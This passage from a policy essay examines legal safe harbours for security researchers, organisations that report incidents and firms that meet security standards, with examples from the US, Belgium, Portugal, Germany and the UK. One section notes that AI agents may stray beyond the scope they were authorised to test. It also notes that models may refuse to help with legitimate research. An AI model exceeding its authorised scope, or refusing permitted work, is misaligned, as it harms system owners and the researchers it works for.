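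Constructive knowledge also depends on what a scan would have found, which varies by model. In Echo's test, each of the three models found on average only about two in five of the flaws that they reported between them. A vendor that had carefully run one of them would therefore have missed about three-fifths of the flaws. If the law treated every flaw that some model could find as known, that vendor would be liable for the flaws it missed despite its search.

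Hindsight can make a flaw seem easier to find than it was. Once attackers have used a flaw, an expert witness can point a newer model at the right part of the program and find it within hours, as Chainguard did with the PHP flaw. A fairer test would use a model that was available before the attack, run it on the whole product without any hint, and repeat the scan several times. The vendor should have known about the flaw if the model found it in nine runs out of ten, but has a good defence if the model found it only once and the vendor kept a record of its own scan.

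## Whom a safe harbour should protect, and on what conditions

A vendor's record of its own scan helps it in court only if the court treats the record as a sign of care. A safe harbour is a rule that protects someone from legal consequences if they meet stated conditions, and it can require courts to treat the record that way. Legislators use the term for three protections, which cover people who look for flaws in other people's systems, organisations that report flaws or incidents, and organisations that met a security standard before a breach.

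### People who look for flaws

Most of the flaws AI has found so far did not require a safe harbour. Reading published source code on your own computer breaks no hacking law, and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *FAQ on the legal vulnerability reporting procedure* notes that researchers who commit no offence have little need for legal protection. Researchers face legal risk when they test someone else's live system or break a digital lock on a device. Better protection would therefore do little about curl's backlog, but it affects whether outsiders check hospital portals, routers and cars.

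| Protection | Status in early December 2026 | Duty to report | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department charging policy | In use since May 2022 | None | Covers only federal criminal charges |
| US copyright exemption | Renewed in 2024, until October 2027 | None | Covers only the breaking of digital locks |
| Company promises not to sue | Common in disclosure policies | Set by each company | Bind only the company that makes them |
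| Belgium | In force since 2023 | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Covers only Belgian law |
| Portugal | In force since 3 April 2026 | Immediately | May exclude people who hope for a reward |
| Germany | Draft of 2024 lapsed | No fixed time in the draft | Never became law |
| United Kingdom | Planned | Stop testing once a flaw appears | About 300 people would qualify |

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Under *9-48.000*, the part of the Department of Justice's manual that covers the Act, federal prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant intended and carried out good-faith security research. The researcher must have accessed the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to make that kind of device or service safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owner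 does not qualify.

Prosecutors also won't bring a case just because someone broke a website's terms of service. But if the owner sends a clear written demand to stop, and the researcher understands it, the Department treats any later access as unauthorised.

The policy ends by stating that nobody can enforce it in court. It does not bind state prosecutors, and Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that it has no effect on civil lawsuits under the Act. A company embarrassed by a report can still sue the person who sent it.

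American copyright law separately bans breaking the digital locks that protect software. Every three years the Copyright Office considers exemptions, and since 2015 one has covered good-faith security research on devices that the researcher lawfully acquired or has the owner's permission to test. The Justice Department took its definition of good faith from the Office's 2021 recommendation, so both protections use the same test. The exemption is not a defence under any other law. A researcher may break the lock on her own router, but the hacking law still applies if she uses what she learned to log in to the manufacturer's server.

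Companies fill part of this gap by promising not to sue anyone who follows their rules. HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for companies, promotes a standard version of this promise. Writing for HackerOne in *A Safer Future for Security Research*, Woolslayer (2025) acknowledges that the promise leaves researchers exposed to legal action by anyone it does not bind. If the power supplier in the earlier example promised not to sue, the firm that hosts its customer website still could.

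### A reporting deadline as the price of protection

Belgium has gone further than most countries by writing protection into its law. Anyone may test a system located in Belgium without the owner's permission if they intend no harm and do only what is needed to prove the flaw. Copying a little data may be acceptable, but guessing passwords by brute force, phishing and installing malware usually are not. Researchers need a written agreement before testing police, defence and some other systems.

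To be protected by Belgium's safe harbour, a researcher must send a short notice to the organisation and to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national CSIRT, within 24 hours of discovering a potential flaw, and a full description within 72 hours. Anyone who misses either deadline loses the protection. Both periods start when the researcher should reasonably have known of the flaw, after a reasonable time to check it. Researchers who want to publish need the Centre's consent, although they may treat 90 days of silence after a formal request as permission.

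One reason to act quickly is that unknown flaws are now generally exploited in under 24 hours, according to an earlier notice from the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (2025). That may be true of flaws that attackers already know about, but most flaws are never attacked.

Belgium's deadlines suit a researcher who finds one flaw at a time. An AI tool could find the same flaw at 300 Belgian organisations in an afternoon, and the researcher would have to send each one a separate notice. If a short notice took ten minutes, sending all 300 would take 50 hours, but the law allows only 24. Writing full descriptions, at half an hour each, would take another 150 hours.

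The researcher could keep the protection by checking only ten organisations a day, which would mean less than seven hours of daily paperwork, but the last organisation would not hear about the flaw for a month. The law would work better if the researcher could send the Centre one description and a list of the affected organisations, and the Centre passed the warning on. Several flaws in one organisation can already go into a single report.

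The publication rule also conflicts with the shorter disclosure deadlines that finders have adopted. Project Zero, for example, will publish on Day 30 from 2028. A researcher who broke into a Belgian system to confirm a flaw and then published on that schedule without the Centre's agreement could lose protection for the break-in.

Belgian protection also applies only within Belgium. Mondaq's *Protecting ethical hackers under Belgian law* warns that local laws may apply if the researcher is abroad, the target company is established elsewhere or its servers are outside Belgium. A researcher may not know where a hospital's records are stored until after getting into its systems.

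Portugal added a similar exemption in its revised cybersecurity law, which took effect in April, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). The researcher must report immediately to the system's owner, the data holder and the national authority, and delete any data within ten days after the flaw is fixed. Woolslayer describes the condition on money as a ban on "improper financial gain". Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* describes a stricter ban on acting to obtain an economic advantage. If courts take the stricter reading, a researcher who hopes for a reward could lose the exemption.

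Without a safe harbour, researchers in Germany risk being fined. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 after he used a password he had found in a company's software to open a database holding the details of about 700,000 shoppers. An appeal court upheld the fine that November. The same month, the justice ministry published a draft law exempting people who access a system to find a flaw and report it to someone who can fix it. The government collapsed within days, and no later version appears to have become law.

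The UK's plan is much narrower than Belgium's law. Unnamed people briefed on it told The Record, for its article *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, that the new defence would cover only scanning of systems exposed to the internet. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, so they could not check that it was real. Companies would therefore receive more of the unconfirmed reports that already overwhelm maintainers. Researchers would also need British nationality and an accreditation held by about 300 people, or 0.4% of the profession. The Home Office said in May that it was still refining the proposal, and no such defence appears to have become law since.

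### Whether legal fear stops research

Surveys suggest that researchers worry about the law, but they don't measure how much research the worry prevents. Computer Weekly cites a November 2020 finding by CyberUp, a campaign to reform the UK's Computer Misuse Act, that 80% of security professionals feared prosecution for doing their jobs. People who share the campaign's concern were probably more likely to answer. In a US Commerce Department agency's survey of researchers, published in 2016, 60% of respondents gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw. That is closer to measuring behaviour, but the answers still describe only what researchers might do.

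The best sign of changed behaviour is an industry claim, reported by The Record, that some British firms already send sensitive research through countries with clearer laws. If that is true, the UK loses the work but not the findings.

Researchers could test whether legal protection increases reporting by counting the valid flaws outsiders reported to Belgian organisations before and after the 2023 law. They could compare the change with that in the Netherlands, which had a long-standing disclosure policy and made no similar change that year. If Belgian reports doubled while Dutch reports rose by a quarter, legal protection would be a likely cause. American federal agencies received thousands of reports after promising not to take legal action, but this is less useful evidence because they opened an address for reports at the same time.

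### When an AI agent does the looking

Laws that protect researchers generally assume that a person decides what to test, but an autonomous agent may decide for itself and try hundreds of routes into a system before anyone reads its log.

Under the American charging policy, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. A tester would probably be safe from federal charges if her agent strayed from a client's network into a supplier's without her knowledge. But someone who told an agent to test whatever it could reach would struggle to show that the work was designed to avoid harm.

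Belgium's law covers any person or company and doesn't require testing by hand, but an AI agent can quickly break the law's conditions, for example by trying thousands of passwords. The UK's plan would require accredited researchers to run tests personally, and The Record found that it did not address AI agents.

Researchers may also find that the model refuses to help. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, August 2026) reviews ten bills from seven American states. Four of the bills have become law. The bills regulate large AI developers and create no offence for researchers, but none contains a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses an AI model.

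Some AI bills and laws could treat authorised testing by AI agents as a cyberattack. Michigan's bill would require developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", without addressing whether the system's owner agreed to the test. Laws in California, Illinois and New York cover attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. This excludes tests in which a person directs each step, but could include an authorised test that an agent runs overnight. Connecticut avoids the problem by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation.

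All of these measures concern disasters, typically more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and no ordinary test causes harm on that scale. Disclose.io argues that developers will still respond by blocking the underlying skills, since they can't tell in advance which request might lead to a disaster. It presents this as an inference, and notes that the companies were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills. Developers could settle the question by publishing how often they refuse requests from testers who have proved they have permission.

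A refusal harms a researcher less than losing an account. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws in their systems. Protection against criminal charges does not prevent such bans.

A workable rule for agents would protect the person who set the agent's limits in advance, kept a complete log, could stop the agent at any time, and reported any intrusion outside those limits as soon as they learned of it. Testers would have a reason to hide honest mistakes if the rule didn't protect them, but without the reporting condition, a careless tester could blame the agent for everything.

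### Organisations that report

Organisations fear that their reports will be used as evidence against them. Under Article 17 of the CRA, the mere act of notifying does not expose a manufacturer to increased liability, and NIS2 has a similar clause for essential services. These clauses protect the filing but not the conduct it describes. If the Dutch file-transfer company reports on Day 56 that attackers are using the flaw in its product, nobody can treat the report as an admission that adds to the company's liability. A customer can still sue over the flaw, and regulators can still ask why the company took 50 days to fix it.

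Germany protects organisations further when they report a loss of personal data under the GDPR. Authorities there may use the notice in proceedings to fine the organisation only if it consents.

CIRCIA's protections are broader than the CRA's, although CIRCIA's duty to report is not yet in force. Federal, state and local governments may not use information obtained solely through a report to take enforcement action against the company that filed it. Courts may not admit as evidence the report or any document the company created solely to prepare it. Companies have a reason to report before they are asked, because those that fail to report and receive a subpoena from CISA lose much of this protection. CISA may pass what it learns from the subpoena to prosecutors and regulators.

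The word "solely" limits what CIRCIA can do about the lawyers who told investigators not to write things down. A document written to help the IT staff repair their systems has another purpose, so it would not qualify for protection. Lawyers could respond by putting the useful details in the report to CISA and leaving them out of the one the IT staff read.

A different American law protects voluntary sharing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA despite the shared initials, shields companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of an attack with the government or with each other. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains that the Act also exempts what they share from public-records requests and preserves legal privilege. The Act's definition of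 a threat indicator includes a vulnerability, so it covers a company that warns a competitor about a flaw. Companies that join a sharing group take on no duty under the Act to act on the warnings they receive.

Congress has let these protections lapse twice. They expired on 30 September 2025, were renewed on 12 November, expired again on 30 January 2026 and were renewed on 3 February. The February renewal was retroactive to the first expiry, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A further stopgap moved the end date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*), and a longer renewal does not appear to have passed by early December.

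Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the cyber threat-sharing law to 2035, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has delayed the renewal, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He wants it to include a ban on government pressure on social media companies.

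The lapses should have shown whether the protection affects behaviour. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange information about attacks, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. His members already had sharing agreements and habits, so they were the least likely to stop. Bright Defense's *CISA 2015 Faces September 30 Expiration* cites a July 2025 finding by the US Government Accountability Office that federal agencies' work under the Act had helped sharing, but the finding does not show how much companies would have shared without the Act.

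Even a daily count of shared warnings would be hard to interpret, because the first lapse coincided almost exactly with a government shutdown, when many of the officials who receive the warnings were not working. Companies may also have guessed, correctly, that Congress would renew the protections retroactively. The effect on companies' planning is clearer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) notes that firms cannot tell whether they can rely on the Act in the long term.

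### Organisations that meet a security standard

Several American states reward companies that had a written security programme before a breach. The programme usually has to follow a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The table below compares four of the states' laws.

| Law | What a compliant company gains | How a known, unfixed flaw affects it |
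|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | A defence against claims that poor security caused the breach | No specific rule |
| Utah, 2021 | The same, plus a defence against some claims about its response and notices | The defence fails if the company had actual notice of the threat, did not act in a reasonable time, and the threat caused the breach |
| Connecticut, 2021 | No punitive damages (money awarded to punish, beyond the victims' losses) | No specific rule, but gross negligence removes the protection |
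| Texas, 2025, companies with fewer than 250 employees | No punitive damages | No specific rule |

Texas adjusts the standard to the company's size. A firm with fewer than 20 employees needs only basic measures such as password rules and staff training, while one with 100 or more has to follow a full framework.

A complete defence protects a company much more than a limit on punitive damages does. Suppose a breach costs 10,000 people $200 each, or $2 million in total, and a court would add $4 million in punitive damages. A company without a programme would pay $6 million. A compliant company would pay $2 million in Connecticut or Texas. In Ohio or Utah, it would pay nothing if its defence succeeded.

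The Ohio approach gives companies a stronger reason to adopt a programme but no reason to do more afterwards. If extra work would cut the chance of this breach by ten percentage points, it would save the compliant Connecticut company $200,000 in damages on average and the compliant Ohio company nothing. Courts rarely award punitive damages after a breach, so the protection in Connecticut and Texas may be worth too little to change what companies do.

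No published study appears to measure whether any of these laws increased security spending or reduced breaches. Most breach lawsuits settle before a court decides whether the company met the standard, so there are also few rulings to study. The nearest evidence is the earlier finding that hospitals encrypted more data where doing so excused them from sending notices. Organisations do respond when a law specifies what they must do to be protected, but doing it may not make them much safer.

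Texas's law could help show whether a safe harbour improves security, because it protects only firms with fewer than 250 employees. Researchers could compare security spending and breaches at firms with 230 to 249 employees and firms with 250 to 270, before and after the law took effect in September 2025. Firms so close in size should face similar attacks and costs. If security spending rose 15% in the smaller group and 5% in the larger, the law would probably explain much of the gap. The comparison should allow for firms that avoid hiring to stay under the limit.

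### Paperwork and victims

Critics object that a safe harbour rewards a company for its written policies. Equifax's policy called for critical fixes within 48 hours, yet the company left a system unpatched for months. The state laws partly answer this objection by requiring a company to follow its programme as well as write it. But a framework such as NIST's describes the results an organisation should aim for and sets no order or date for repairs. A firm with 400 known flaws could follow it, fix the easiest ones first, and keep its protection after attackers exploited the most serious one.

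The other objection is that a safe harbour leaves victims with the losses. In the Ohio example, 10,000 people lose $2 million and recover none of it, although they had no say in the company's security. Supporters can answer that many victims recover little anyway and gain more when a breach is prevented. That answer depends on the laws preventing breaches, and nobody has shown that they do.

Utah's exception for known threats penalises companies that search for flaws, although it appears to solve the paperwork problem. Two Utah companies might have the same 400 flaws and the same written programme, but one scans its systems and fixes 100 flaws a year while the other never scans. If attackers get in through a flaw that both companies have, only the company that scanned had actual notice, so only it can lose its defence. A court could decide that a reasonable time to fix a flaw depends on how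 many others were waiting to be fixed, but the statute does not include this rule.

Under Texas's separate AI law, by contrast, a company can avoid prosecution for a violation that it discovers through its own review if it also follows a recognised framework for managing AI risk, according to Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*. Legislators could offer the same protection to companies that find flaws in their own software, but they would have to specify what a company must do after finding them.

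### Conditions for a firm with hundreds of known flaws

The protection could depend on whether the firm fixed its flaws in order of danger. The following conditions are a draft, and no legislature has tested this combination:

1. The firm records each finding with the date it arrived, whether it came from a scan or an outsider. It keeps rejected findings and its reasons for rejecting them.
2. It ranks the flaws by published questions, such as the four that CISA now asks federal agencies to answer. Flaws that attackers are already using come first. If the firm rates a flaw lower than the finder did, it explains why.
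3. It employs enough people to keep the number of open serious flaws from rising from one quarter to the next.
4. If it can't fix a serious flaw soon, it switches off the affected feature or tells customers how to protect themselves.
5. An outside reviewer checks a random sample of the findings that the firm rejected or postponed.
6. Opponents cannot use the list alone as proof of carelessness. A firm that relies on the list in court must show all of it.
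7. A firm that skips a flaw without a good reason loses protection for harm caused by that flaw, but keeps it for the rest.
8. The protection covers fines and punitive damages. Victims can recover their actual losses on the same terms whether or not the firm had found the flaw.

The third condition prevents a firm from qualifying by ranking its flaws well while hiring almost nobody to fix them. Suppose a firm has 400 open flaws, 60 of them serious, and can fix ten a week, while twelve new ones arrive, three of them serious. If it always fixes serious flaws first, it clears them in about nine weeks and can then keep up with new ones. Its total backlog still grows by two a week, so a rule requiring the whole list to shrink would punish a firm that was doing the most important work. If all twelve new flaws each week were serious, the number of serious flaws would grow by two a week, and the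 firm would fail the condition unless it hired more people or stopped selling some of its software.

Firms could also pass by calling serious flaws minor, so the outside check is essential. If a firm had wrongly rejected or downgraded one finding in ten, a reviewer who looked at 40 at random would have a 98.5% chance of finding at least one mistake. At half an hour each, the review would take 20 hours, which a large firm can manage every year. A ten-person firm probably cannot, so the law could require only that firms that small fix flaws under attack and warn their customers about the other serious ones.

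The sixth condition is meant to address the problem of lawyers keeping recommendations out of written reports. The list would help a firm in court if the order of its entries made sense, but would hurt the firm if it had left out awkward entries. The list would also be useful to attackers, so regulators should inspect it at the firm and not collect copies.

The last condition matters most for victims, and it also preserves the incentive to search. In the earlier liability example, searching cost the vendor more only because victims recovered more often for known flaws. If victims are equally likely to recover whether or not the vendor knew about the flaw, a vendor that searches and fixes the worst flaws pays less because there is less harm to compensate. Europe's new product liability rules already work this way for injured individuals. In the United States, where most people cannot recover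 financial losses from a software company, the condition would preserve only existing claims, such as those against companies that lose personal data.

If attackers broke into the firm with 400 flaws through an ordinary one ranked 212th, the firm could show that no attacker was known to have used it before and that its staff had been fixing more dangerous flaws. It would compensate customers who had a claim but pay no fine or punitive damages. If they got in through one of the 60 serious flaws, and managers had postponed fixing it to finish a new feature, the firm would lose the protection for that attack.
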